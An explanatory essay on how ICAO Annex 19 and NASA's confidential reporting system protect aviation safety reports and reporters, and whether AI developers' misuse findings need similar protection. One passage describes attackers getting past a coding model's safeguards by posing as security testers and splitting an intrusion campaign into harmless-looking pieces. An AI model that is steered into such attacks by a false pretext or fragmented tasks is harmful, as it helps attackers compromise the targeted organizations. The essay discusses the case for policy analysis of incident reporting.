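# Legal protection of safety data and reporters under ICAO Annex 19, and whether AI developers need the same

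## Why aviation limits how its safety findings can be used

Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets international rules for how governments and aviation companies manage safety. With three exceptions, its Appendix 3 requires governments to keep safety reports from being used in disciplinary cases or lawsuits or disclosed to the public, and to shield the people and companies that supply them. This protection is unusual, because a company's candid account of its own mistakes is usually the first thing a judge or journalist would ask for. Aviation authorities came to believe that people would stop writing such accounts if anyone could use them for any purpose. AI developers now keep comparable records about people who use their systems to do harm, and must decide how freely to write and share them.

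### ICAO and the force of its rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that adopts the Annexes, and it serves 193 countries. Its founding treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), is usually called the Chicago Convention. In Article 37, the member states promise to work towards the highest practicable uniformity in their aviation rules and give ICAO the job of adopting international standards to achieve it. The standards are in 19 Annexes on subjects such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. ICAO now counts over 12,000 rules across the Annexes and six companion sets of procedures.

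Annex 19 contains both Standards and Recommended Practices. States must follow a Standard or notify ICAO of how their own rules differ, but they undertake only to try to follow a Recommended Practice. Protection for voluntary reports, which a person chooses to make, is a Standard, while protection for mandatory reports, which the law requires, is only a Recommended Practice.

In *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the letter that sent the current text to governments, ICAO says Standards have "a conditional binding force" because they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. Albisinni (2022), writing on ICAO as a case of global regulation, calls them highly effective considering that they are not formally binding. The two descriptions are more compatible than they sound. A state can lawfully opt out, but Article 38 obliges it to give notice, and ICAO makes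 the notice available to other states. Other states can therefore see the opt-out when notices are current, but ICAO's Assembly and Council have complained repeatedly that states do not keep them current.

ICAO treats interpreting and implementing its rules as each state's sovereign responsibility, so a pilot who faces dismissal over a safety report will usually have to rely on her own country's law. The same Standard can therefore provide strong protection in one country and very little in another. ICAO's Council adopted the latest amendment to Annex 19 in June 2025, and it applies from 26 November 2026.

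### What a safety management system does with a report

States must require airlines, maintenance firms, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services, certified airports and some others to run a safety management system (SMS). An SMS is an organization's standing process for finding hazards, controlling the risks they create and checking that the controls work. The US version is Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, published as *Safety Management Systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules.

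Suppose several crews at one airline report that they nearly set the wrong altitude after the same kind of radio instruction. The airline first has to identify the hazard, perhaps two instructions that sound alike. It then assesses the risk by estimating how likely the mistake is and how bad the result could be, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, the airline designs a control, such as an extra cross-check between the two pilots. Before introducing the control, it must judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. Afterwards it gathers data on whether the control works. If the near-misses continue, the airline must analyse the problem again from the beginning.

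All of this depends on information. The American rule requires companies to collect it through monitoring, audits, investigations and a confidential system in which employees can report hazards and incidents "without concern of reprisal". A company that identifies a hazard must notify any organization that contributes to the safety of its products or services and could act on it. Manufacturers that hold both the design and production approvals for a product must also send the regulator a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months.

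### Why reports dry up

Accident investigations alone cannot provide enough data for such a system. Accidents are rare, and each tends to come from an unlucky combination of circumstances. In *Protection of Information from Safety Data Collection Systems*, an article on ICAO's early legal guidance, Espinola, Costa and Maurino point to the small errors that are common in an ordinary working day: a wrong frequency, a misdialled altitude, a mishandled switch. They argue that these errors have the same potential for damage as the ones that end in accidents, but crews cope with them or some other defence stops them. An investigator who studies only accidents therefore learns little about how these defences normally work.

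Some of these errors leave electronic traces and trained observers can record others, but many are known only to the people involved. An edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* older than the latest amendment describes an air traffic controller who briefly lost consciousness at work. No aircraft came too close to another, and the only proof of the event was the controller's own report. The employer has to act, and may need to take the controller off active duty, arrange a medical examination and perhaps end the controller's career. ICAO advises doing all this without harming the controller's finances or reputation. It thinks others would be highly unlikely to report similar episodes if the employer simply fired the controller.

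The argument for protection is based on cases like this one. Reporting one's own mistake is close to confessing. The report mostly benefits strangers on future flights, but any punishment falls on the person who wrote it. Someone who expects punishment can avoid it by staying silent, which leaves no record. A single well-known dismissal also discourages colleagues from reporting. The safety department then receives fewer reports and cannot tell whether operations have become safer or staff have become warier about what they admit.

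According to a note in Appendix 3 of ICAO Annex 19, using safety data for purposes other than safety "may inhibit" its future availability. This prediction about behaviour needs testing against actual reporting rates. Espinola and colleagues described a trend towards using safety data for discipline and enforcement and as evidence in court, with criminal charges against some individuals. They gave no figures for the trend or its effect on reporting.

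States differ on how much protection to give reports that the law makes compulsory. Some protect them less than voluntary reports because people need less encouragement to do what the law already requires. Others protect both kinds equally because, as ICAO explains, a legal duty may not be enough to bring in the relevant reports, and protection can draw out details that a reporter would otherwise omit. The controller's blackout shows the difficulty of relying on a legal duty, since no inspector could have detected a failure to report it.

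Automatic recording weakens the case for protection a little, because a flight recorder doesn't need anyone's cooperation. ICAO still wants the same protection for recordings, because it worries that employees who see their employer use any captured data to punish someone will become reluctant to file voluntary reports.

ICAO took some time to turn this reasoning into rules. Its Assembly first asked for legal guidance, which ICAO drew from some states' existing laws and proposed to attach to Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. By 2016 the guidance accompanied Annex 19 instead, and that year ICAO's Council upgraded it to Standards and Recommended Practices, in a new appendix that became applicable in November 2019.

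### Three uses to fear, and two things to protect

Discipline, litigation and public disclosure affect people and companies in different ways. Discipline usually comes from an employer and falls on the individual, who may lose pay or a job. Litigation includes civil claims for damages, which mostly threaten the company, and criminal prosecution, which can put a pilot or a controller in prison. Public disclosure can happen without any accusation, because many countries have right-to-know laws, such as freedom of information acts, that let the public request government records. The findings an airline sends to its regulator may therefore be published in the press. ICAO is also concerned about disputes unrelated to flight safety, such as local fights over airport noise and land use, in which one side might want to use safety reports against the other.

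Annex 19 does allow states to use safety data for preventive, corrective or remedial action, including action against a licence to keep an unfit pilot from flying. ICAO acknowledges that the person affected may still see this as punishment.

The rule protects both the data and its source, and one protection can fail while the other holds. An employer might keep a report confidential and still dismiss its author. A regulator might publish the facts without the name, which does the author no harm unless the facts reveal who the author is. If only one airline in a country flies a certain type of aircraft, for instance, naming the type identifies the airline. Anonymity also limits analysts, who cannot go back to an unknown reporter with questions.

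The sources that Annex 19 protects include organizations as well as individuals, so a company that volunteers its findings to a regulator is covered. In ICAO's interpretation, the protection does not automatically include people who are only mentioned in a report, though states may choose to cover them.

### Just culture, discovery and privilege

The limit on discipline rests on a policy called just culture, under which employers do not punish honest errors. ICAO's test is whether someone else with the same training and experience could reasonably be expected to do, or fail to do, the same thing. A pilot who misreads an ambiguous display would normally pass that test, but just culture still allows punishment for gross negligence and wilful wrongdoing, such as flying drunk. The safety policy in a company's SMS must make clear in advance which behaviour is unacceptable and when disciplinary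 action will not apply.

An employer's promise not to punish does not stop an outsider from suing. In the United States and some other countries, lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which one side can compel the other to hand over documents. A privilege is a legal right to withhold a document or communication, such as what a client tells a lawyer in confidence, from a court or an opponent. A company's internal safety analysis is not privileged merely because it is candid or useful.

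Suppose a passenger injured on a flight sues the airline, and her lawyer asks for general access to the SMS files, hoping to find reports that have little to do with the injury but make the airline look careless. ICAO recommends that the court start from a presumption against use of the protected material. The passenger would have to specify what she wants and show that it is relevant and that she cannot get the same information elsewhere. ICAO says that where formal rules govern evidence, the state has to create this protection by legislation or regulation, and a company cannot arrange it for itself.

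The passenger may have a serious interest in those files, because they could contain the only evidence that the airline knew about the fault that injured her. Annex 19 therefore asks states to balance the protection of safety data against the proper administration of justice. Anyone writing such a rule, in any industry, has to decide how far to limit an injured person's access to evidence.

### The same problem in an AI company

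A misuse finding is an AI developer's internal record that someone used, or tried to use, its system to cause harm, with any analysis of what happened. Some findings become public. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that attackers had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organizations. It judged that they were working for the Chinese state. The model carried out most of the operation, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The attackers got past its safeguards partly by posing as security testers and splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces. Such a finding can change a risk assessment much as a near-miss report does. An assessor who had assumed that attackers use a model mainly for advice would have to raise the estimate of what a small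 group can do with it, and would also have to ask whether existing controls can recognize an attack split into pieces.

The parallel with aviation is loose in one respect, because an AI developer can often find misuse in its own usage logs without waiting for anyone to confess, and the wrongdoer is typically a customer. Fear of dismissal therefore probably matters less than it does to a pilot, and fear of lawsuits and publicity probably matters more. But the company still chooses how closely to look, analysts choose whether to write down their frank opinions of why a safeguard failed, and managers choose who can read those opinions and whether to share them with regulators, other developers or the public. A plaintiff could later seek any of the resulting documents in discovery, while the people who assess the system's risks can weigh only the information they receive. The case for legal protection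 therefore depends on whether legal exposure makes developers record, circulate or share less than they otherwise would, and whether a rule like aviation's would help enough to justify what victims, regulators and the public would give up.

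## What Appendix 3 requires and when it allows exceptions

Two parts of Annex 19 contain the rules on protecting safety reports. Chapter 5.4 specifies which reports a state must protect and what its own authorities may still do with them. Appendix 3 lists the forbidden uses and the grounds for exceptions. ICAO gives an appendix the same force as the Standards and Recommended Practices it belongs to. The notes between its paragraphs do not have that force, although several useful protections appear only there. Chapter 7 of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* explains the rules at length, but it is non-binding guidance.

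### Voluntary and mandatory reports

Paragraph 5.4.1, a Standard, obliges states to protect safety data from voluntary reporting systems, safety information derived from those data, and the sources of both. Safety data are raw facts, such as a pilot's account of a misheard instruction. They become safety information once someone has organized or analysed them into a usable form. Paragraph 5.4.2 only recommends the same protection for mandatory reports.

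States must notify ICAO only of differences from Standards, so a state can leave mandatory reports unprotected without telling anyone, although ICAO's Assembly urges states to notify it of such gaps too. A country may therefore comply fully with Annex 19 even if its prosecutors can freely read mandatory reports.

Kenneth Quinn thought the law should go no further. He was general counsel of the Flight Safety Foundation, which campaigns for aviation safety, and vice chair of the ICAO task force whose work contributed to the present rule. AeroSafety World's *Shaping Safeguards* (2012) reports his argument that the press and public should be able to see records of malfunctions and defects, and that disclosure does not deter these reports because they are mandatory. This is persuasive for a cracked part, which an inspector can find even if nobody reports it, but less so for a lapse that only one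 person knows about.

Amendment 2, the latest, makes the gap slightly more of a problem because it requires states to feed mandatory reports into their national system for collecting and processing safety data. A state that has not adopted the recommendation may now hold two records of the same event in that system and have a duty to protect only one.

The amendment also broadened the definition of safety data from facts used to maintain or improve safety to facts that could be used for that purpose. Presumably, an airline therefore does not have to show that anyone has read or acted on a report for the facts in it to qualify.

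### Action that needs no exception

Paragraph 5.4.3 bars states from using or releasing safety data for purposes other than maintaining or improving safety, unless a competent authority finds that an exception applies. A competent authority is the court, regulator or other body that the state designates to decide. Paragraph 5.4.4 still allows states to take any preventive, corrective or remedial action that aviation safety requires.

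The manual distinguishes preventive, corrective and remedial action by purpose. Preventive action keeps an event from happening or happening again. Corrective action deals with a particular shortcoming, such as a pilot's failure to show the required competence. Remedial action addresses the underlying cause, often through training, though it can also mean suspending or revoking a licence. One order can serve several of these purposes, for instance by requiring a pilot to retrain and grounding her until she finishes.

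A regulator can therefore rely on a protected report to justify revoking a licence, and rely on it again if the licence holder appeals, without asking anyone for an exception. In ICAO's view, the action must have a clear and demonstrable link to safety, and states should prohibit uses of a report that have a purely punitive aim and effect. Because of the word "purely", a suspension with a real safety purpose seems to be allowed even if the regulator also wants to punish the pilot.

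ICAO gives the example of an air traffic controller who reported losing consciousness at work. The safety staff need to know who wrote the report before they can investigate, so they cannot protect the controller by removing the name. Taking the controller off duty, ordering a medical review and even retiring the controller based on its results need no exception, because these steps guard against a second blackout at work. Dismissing the controller for blacking out would be a disciplinary use of the report, which Appendix 3 forbids unless an exception applies.

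Retirement and dismissal both end the controller's career, but they differ in the employer's reason and in ICAO's advice to protect the controller's finances and reputation. Neither Chapter 5.4 nor Appendix 3 has a rule about who pays a controller who can no longer work. ICAO addresses this indirectly, through the states that approve each company's SMS, which can use that power to make employers adopt protective policies.

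The outcome could also change if the medical review showed that the controller had hidden a diagnosis to keep working. The blackout might then be the result of wilful misconduct, and an authority could release the report for use in disciplinary proceedings.

### What states must forbid

Appendix 3 opens with general duties. States must balance protection against the administration of justice, specify the conditions under which data and sources qualify for protection, and keep the data available for safety work.

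Section 2 requires states to ensure that nobody uses safety data in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees, operational personnel or organizations. States must also prevent public disclosure and any other use that does not maintain or improve safety.

In ICAO's reading, "proceedings" can cover every step towards making, enforcing or reviewing a decision that affects someone's rights. That would include pre-trial discovery, a licence hearing and an employer's internal disciplinary process. The manual's guidance on criminal trials is narrower than the ban. It advises states to prohibit the use of an accused person's own voluntary report "if it is not directly related to the alleged criminal act", which leaves open whether a directly related report may be used.

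States must set up a formal procedure for giving protection, so that people know the rules before they decide whether to report. Protection continues after a leak, so if a newspaper obtains a report, ICAO advises the state not to disclose any more of it.

### The three exceptions

Only a competent authority can lift the ban, and only on one of three grounds. Appendix 3 letters them (a) to (c).

| Ground for release | What the authority must find | Must it weigh the harm to future reporting? |
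| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Serious wrongdoing | Facts reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity may have caused the event | No |
| (b) Justice | Release is necessary for the proper administration of justice | Yes |
| (c) Safety | Release is necessary for maintaining or improving safety | Yes |

#### Serious wrongdoing

According to ICAO, this exception requires only that the facts give a reasonable basis for concluding that wrongdoing may have caused the event. The authority doesn't need proof of wrongdoing, or even a finding that wrongdoing probably caused the event.

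National law defines the three kinds of wrongdoing. The manual describes gross negligence as serious disregard of an obvious risk, whether or not the person fully appreciated it. Wilful misconduct means doing something one knows to be wrong, or not caring whether it is wrong. The manual does not explain "criminal activity", which may be the widest of the three. If a country's criminal law punishes ordinary carelessness that kills someone, this exception could cover honest mistakes, even though just culture is supposed to protect people who make them.

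Once the authority finds such facts, Appendix 3 does not require it to consider how release will affect future reporting. This is sensible, because just culture was never meant to protect a drunk pilot, and few people would want a reporting system that protected one. But the exception requires only suspicion. An authority may release the report of someone who turns out to have done nothing worse than misread a display, and colleagues will have seen the release long before any acquittal.

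ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* softens this with a condition that is not in Appendix 3. The authority should be satisfied that it needs the contents of the report to decide whether the conduct amounts to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. If it can reasonably decide from other evidence, it should give more weight to protection. This would keep many reports protected, but a judge who reads only the binding text has no reason to apply the condition.

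The authority must review the material before ruling on the other two exceptions. The wrongdoing exception does not require this review, but ICAO accepts that the authority will often have to assess the report to judge whether the conduct qualifies, which means reading it before deciding whether anyone may read it.

#### The administration of justice

Here the authority has to answer two questions. The first is whether justice requires the release. It may not if the same facts are available elsewhere, and ICAO suggests that the authority can refuse access until the requester has exhausted all reasonable alternatives.

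If the release is necessary, the authority weighs its benefits against "the adverse domestic and international impact" it is likely to have on the future collection and availability of safety data. The domestic harm includes making the reporter, and colleagues who hear about the case, reluctant to report in future. Internationally, a foreign regulator could stop sharing safety information, since states must agree on a level of protection before they exchange it.

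Appendix 3 gives no method for estimating any of this. The comparison is also hard because it usually sets a named person with a claim or a charge to answer against a forecast about reports that unknown people might not write. A judge can easily find the forecast too weak. In a Canadian civil case that AeroSafety World mentions, the judge saw no evidence that disclosing cockpit recordings would make pilots talk less freely. Figures such as the number of reports before and after an earlier disclosure would help anyone defending protected files.

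According to a note, the authority also takes the source's consent into account. ICAO treats promises of confidentiality as especially important because breaking one affects both the person who received it and everyone who learns it was broken.

#### Safety

Annex 19 already permits the use of safety data for safety, and the safety exception covers release for general purposes. ICAO's examples are training, education and published advice for the wider aviation community. Suppose a regulator wants to print an airline's account of a near-collision in a bulletin for all pilots. It would have to show that safety requires the release, which it might be unable to do if pilots could learn the same lesson from a summary. It would then have to show that the benefit outweighs the risk that this airline and others will send it less information.

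A regulator must therefore weigh the effect on reporting before it publishes a story in a training bulletin, but not before it uses a report to suspend the pilot who wrote it. ICAO explains that licence action serves only safety, so there is no competing interest to weigh, whereas publication involves a separate public interest in education. This is not very convincing, because a suspension could deter reporting more than an anonymous story would. ICAO seems to partly accept this, since it suggests that authorities look for another source of evidence even when they need no exception.

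### Who decides

States can designate different authorities for different situations. ICAO suggests a government department for a request under a right-to-know law, a court or tribunal if the request leads to a lawsuit, and the civil aviation authority for regulatory action. When a company holds the data, the decision could fall to its safety manager or to a panel of managers with an employee representative and, in some states, someone from the regulator. ICAO prefers permanent designations because an authority that handles these questions regularly will decide faster and more consistently.

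One weakness of Appendix 3 is that it doesn't stop an interested party from deciding whether an exception applies. ICAO expects the authority that decides on the wrongdoing exception to be judicial, administrative or prosecutorial in most cases, so a prosecutor may decide whether the facts justify releasing a report that the prosecution wants to use. A company panel would have an interest in withholding a report that embarrasses the company. ICAO thinks responsible internal decisions may well be enough for a company to police itself, but offers no evidence for this.

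ICAO set up a web page to collect decisions by competent authorities, such as courts, so that others could see how to apply the exceptions. In April 2026 the page had examples of laws and policies from the European Union, Australia, Ireland, the United States and Saudi Arabia, but its section for decisions was empty.

### The passenger who wants the files

In ICAO's example, a passenger sues an airline and seeks general access to its safety management system (SMS) files. She would ordinarily rely on the justice exception, and the court would be the competent authority. Suppose that a galley cart rolled down the aisle and hit her, and that she suspects the brakes on the airline's carts had failed before.

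ICAO's presumption against using the files is rebuttable, so the judge can admit specific, relevant evidence that the passenger cannot get elsewhere. A demand for every safety report the airline holds would fail. The passenger might narrow her request to reports about cart brakes from the year before her flight, but she might be able to find evidence of the same fault in maintenance records or get it from cabin crew testimony. The judge may also ask how going without the reports would harm her.

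Suppose the maintenance records don't show what happened and nobody remembers. The reports are then necessary, and the judge reads them and weighs the reasons for and against disclosure. Without them, the claimant's case may fail. But the crews who wrote them may have been promised confidentiality, and their colleagues will probably hear about any disclosure.

The judge can reduce the harm with what Annex 19 calls authoritative safeguards. A protective order could forbid the lawyers from publishing the reports or using them in another case. The judge could also close part of the hearing, remove the crews' names or give the passenger a summary. Appendix 3 requires some safeguard whenever protected data enter disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings, including under the wrongdoing exception. But ICAO points out that using a report in a case can discourage reporting even if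 its contents are not disclosed outside the courtroom.

The passenger could also try to use the wrongdoing exception, which has no balancing test. If several crews reported problems with the same brake and managers did nothing, her lawyer could argue that the airline was grossly negligent. Before seeing the files, she would need facts that point to gross negligence, perhaps from a former employee. The exception therefore gives plaintiffs a reason to allege a more serious fault than their claim for damages requires.

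### Public records, custodians and recordings

States with right-to-know laws must create an exception in them for safety data that people or companies supplied voluntarily. This obligation doesn't extend to mandatory reports. ICAO observes that right-to-know laws do not usually exempt safety data, so the requirement is a change for many governments.

In a country without a right-to-know law, a journalist can still ask for a report, and the competent authority must then judge how much the public needs it. ICAO suggests asking whether people could properly understand the event without the report's contents, or whether the event has safety consequences for travellers. Even a strong public need is not decisive if disclosure would seriously discourage reporting.

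Right-to-know laws generally cover only what the government holds, so ICAO also offers states the option of leaving safety data with the company that collected them. That keeps the data from journalists, but it may also keep them from the regulator, who would then depend on the company to notice a pattern and describe it honestly. This option doesn't work where the law requires companies to report to the state, or where the airport or air traffic service is part of the government.

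Every state must designate a person or organization as custodian of its safety data system to apply the protection. ICAO expects the custodian to know the rules and release data only as they allow.

The last section of Appendix 3 covers recordings of the workplace, such as cockpit voice recordings and the background sound at a controller's desk. ICAO treats these separately because staff may see them as an invasion of privacy that other professions do not have to accept. States must restrict public access to the recordings and treat them as "privileged protected data". The word "privileged" is misleading, because the same three exceptions apply to these recordings as to written reports.

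### From guidance to binding rule

ICAO attached the legal guidance behind Appendix 3 to Annex 13 in 2006 and moved it to the first edition of Annex 19, adopted in 2013. States could adapt the guidance as they liked.

Quinn argued in 2012 that guidance was not enough. Judges were ordering airlines to hand over confidential reports, and he said that "unless there is a law that the judges must follow, they will ignore it". He also objected that the exception for the proper administration of justice was highly ambiguous. The Flight Safety Foundation later backed ICAO's proposals for stronger rules, warning that unions and companies would reconsider taking part in voluntary reporting if courts could force disclosure to establish liability.

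According to a working paper for ICAO's Assembly, governments at ICAO's 2015 safety conference took valid but divergent positions, and there were no clear criteria for what states should protect. The Council adopted a text in March 2016 as part of Amendment 1. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 1 to Annex 19* (2016) shows the old and new wording together. The new rule is more binding, but not stricter in every respect.

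The largest gain for companies was that the ban now covers proceedings against organizations. The guidance had mentioned only proceedings against operational personnel. On several other points the new text gives less protection:

- Under the guidance, anyone seeking disclosure should justify it. The proposal of 2015 also put a duty on the requester, but in the adopted text this shrank to a note, under which the state's procedure "may include" a justification.
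- The guidance had two versions of the wrongdoing exception. One needed evidence that serious misconduct had caused the event, and the other needed only circumstances suggesting that it might have. The new text kept the lower threshold.
- The proposal of 2015 referred to "criminal intent", and the adopted text refers to "criminal activity". Someone can commit a crime of negligence without intending any harm, so the change probably lets more cases through.
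- In the balancing test, the authority used to weigh the impact that release "may have" on future reporting. It now weighs only the impact that release "is likely to have".
- Before publishing a report, states were supposed to comply with privacy law and also to remove names, summarize or aggregate. An "and" became an "or", so either is now enough.

The justice exception kept the phrase Quinn disliked almost unchanged, so the binding rule he wanted has the same ambiguity. The rule also primarily binds governments, so in many countries a judge will follow it only after the legislature has put it into national law.

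Amendment 2 made only minor changes to the wording of Appendix 3, but more interesting changes to the provisions around it. ICAO now requires states to facilitate the sharing of safety information within the aviation community, provided that proper measures confine its use to safety. It also requires, where it previously only recommended, that the responsible state authorities have access to the national data system, and they must now contribute to it. More people will therefore handle safety data under protections that are essentially ten years old.

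### Where the rule stops

Annex 19 requires states to protect safety data and the people who report it. An airline that punishes a pilot for a voluntary report does not break an ICAO rule, although its government may have failed in its duty to protect the pilot. ICAO expects states to pass laws that require companies to apply the same principles.

States have wide freedom in drafting these laws. A note in Appendix 3 allows for differences between legal systems, and each state's law defines gross negligence and determines which body is competent. In 2016 ICAO estimated that states would need two to four years to put the protection into effect, and that those with no such laws would face a moderate to significant financial impact.

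Once authorities open an accident or incident investigation under Annex 13, that Annex protects the investigation records it lists, in place of Annex 19, even after the final report is published. ICAO's definition of an accident is broader than the word suggests. If the cart broke the passenger's leg, the event would qualify, because most fractures count as serious injuries. Her lawyer might then face two sets of rules, Annex 13 for the investigators' records and Annex 19 for the airline's earlier reports about the brakes.

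ICAO's official guidance is older than the current text. In June 2026, ICAO's guidance page still offered the fourth edition of the manual, published in 2018, although ICAO had planned a fifth for late 2025. It also planned a separate manual on protecting safety data and their sources for the last quarter of 2026. Appendix 3 has barely changed since 2016, so the 2018 explanations of the exceptions still fit the current wording.

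## NASA's confidential reports and the waiver of penalties

Pilots in the United States have been able to report their mistakes in confidence since 1976, forty years before ICAO turned its guidance on protecting reports into a Standard. They report to NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can, had first tried to collect the reports itself, with little success.

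### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for confidential reporting, the United pilots reported the incident through their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its own pilots. There was no system for telling other airlines.

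The problem in this case was that the warning went no further than the company, although the crew had admitted the mistake and their employer had acted on it.

In spring 1975 the FAA invited pilots, controllers and anyone else to report hazards to its headquarters. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) promised to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime or accidents. The promise of anonymity was weaker, since the FAA would protect names only if the reporter asked in writing, and only as far as the law allowed.

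The programme got few reports, and most aviation organizations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in the law journal history *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this to distrust of the FAA, which aviation groups believed had manipulated or left out data in an earlier joint study of near-collisions. The FAA had also run a near-miss reporting system from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew that system's immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the system. The main pilots' union wanted a third party to handle the new reports, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that appears to quote the FAA's chronology.

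### A recipient with no power to punish

In August 1975 NASA agreed to take over collecting the reports. It would remove the names, analyse the contents and pass the results to the FAA and the rest of aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA's first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, recorded 1,464 reports in three months.

Eisenbraun says that the volume of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. The figure comes from congressional testimony by people who were defending the programme, so it may be too high. It is still useful evidence, because the FAA had already been offering a broad waiver of punishment. The main differences were that NASA now received the reports instead of the FAA and that reporters no longer had to ask for anonymity. But aviation organizations had also begun recommending the system to their members,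 after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines out of the database. Their endorsement may account for part of the rise, though they presumably gave it in large part because of NASA's role.

A pilot who confesses to the regulator has to trust every official who might later handle her report, including one who is building a case against her. NASA cannot bring such a case. It also has no commercial reputation to protect, whereas an airline that runs its own reporting programme may be tempted to suppress an embarrassing finding. Linda Connell of ASRS told AOPA, the private pilots' association, that it mattered that the rules named NASA as the recipient rather than just a third party outside the FAA. Some proposals for AI incident reporting would also use a neutral recipient.

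The FAA pays for most of NASA's reporting system, so NASA is not completely independent of the regulator. In 2005, trade groups had to help fend off a possible funding cut that could have shut the system down.

### What happens to a report

Almost all reports now arrive electronically. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention soon, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix the problem. An analyst may also telephone the reporter to clarify a point. In 1979, analysts wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those.

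NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, including company names and exact times. It date-stamps the identification strip at the top of the form and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report. The de-identified report may go into a searchable public database, although fewer than 20% of reports do, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

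NASA does not remove names from reports of accidents or crimes. It sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department.

Except for reports of accidents or crimes, section 91.25 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, forbids the FAA to use a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports. ICAO's protections have an exception for serious wrongdoing. The US protections are stricter in that the report of a pilot who broke a flight rule on purpose stays confidential unless there was also a crime or an accident.

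In another respect the American rule is much narrower, since it binds only the FAA and does not mention employers or people who sue. Even so, employers and plaintiffs would have trouble using a report whose author NASA can no longer identify. NASA also publishes many of the reports without identifying the reporters, whereas ICAO bans disclosure by default.

### The conditions of the waiver

The ban on using reports does not protect a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers in some other way, such as from radar data. For that there is a separate waiver of penalties. The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

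- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or an FAA action that shows the person to be unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found, in an enforcement action, that the person broke aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event;
- the person can prove that they delivered or mailed a report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

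The waiver removes the penalty and not the finding. The FAA can still investigate and formally conclude that the pilot broke the rules.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction Not as Easy*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but still refused to call it inadvertent. The waiver also has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports, because the ban is a regulation and the waiver is a policy in a circular that, by its own terms, lacks the force of law. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers who have a separate reporting programme.

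### The fight over immunity

Several of these conditions date from 1979, when Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver. Until then, one person's report protected everybody involved in the incident, and the FAA dropped its investigation when it learned that someone had filed. Bond called this "blanket immunity". He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the immunity had prevented another 116. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

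Bond also argued that reporters no longer needed immunity because NASA had shown it could keep them anonymous. This was reasonable, since the FAA would still have been unable to use the reports. But the head of the pilots' union told its members that nobody would give details of an incident and then let the FAA build a case from them. That misdescribed the proposal, and it shows that the promise of confidentiality did little to reassure people who distrusted the agency making it.

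John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the figures. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed for an administrative reason, because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. A study by ASRS managers found that only about 3% of reports had anything to do with enforcement.

The two sides compromised. From 1979 the waiver covered only the person who filed the report, who had to prove they had filed it and could not have an earlier violation. At first this meant any violation since the programme began, but the current waiver counts only those in the previous five years. The FAA could finish its investigations and record a finding. In return, the ban on using reports became a regulation.

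NASA received more reports after the waiver changed, although supporters of the old waiver had warned that people might stop filing them. It was receiving around 5,500 a year before the change and, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), about 32,000 a year by the late 1990s. Air traffic also grew, and requiring each person to file separately probably produced extra reports of the same events. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that any cut in protection will stop people from reporting. The near-miss system of 1968 to 1971 is better evidence for that idea, but in that case the FAA withdrew immunity altogether and also received the reports itself.

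### A pilot who misses an altitude

Suppose a controller clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet. The pilot enters the wrong altitude in the autopilot and levels off at 10,500. The controller sees this on radar and tells her to descend, and she doesn't come close to another aircraft. Six days later she fills in NASA's online form and explains that she was answering a call from the cabin while she set the altitude.

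The FAA does not see her report, but it opens a case using radar data and the recording of the radio call. Air Facts Journal explains that the agency usually learns about incidents from sources like these. The FAA finds that she broke the rule on following clearances, for which it would normally suspend her licence for, say, 30 days. She produces the stamped strip, which proves that she filed in time. Because her mistake was also inadvertent and she has no earlier violations, the FAA does not suspend her licence.

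But the finding of a violation stands, so if she misses another altitude three years later, she can be suspended even if she files a report the same day. If the FAA also pursues her co-pilot, he needs his own strip. If she had waited until the twelfth day to file, she would have lost the waiver, unless she had only just found out about the deviation and could not reasonably have known sooner. In either case, the FAA could not use her report against her.

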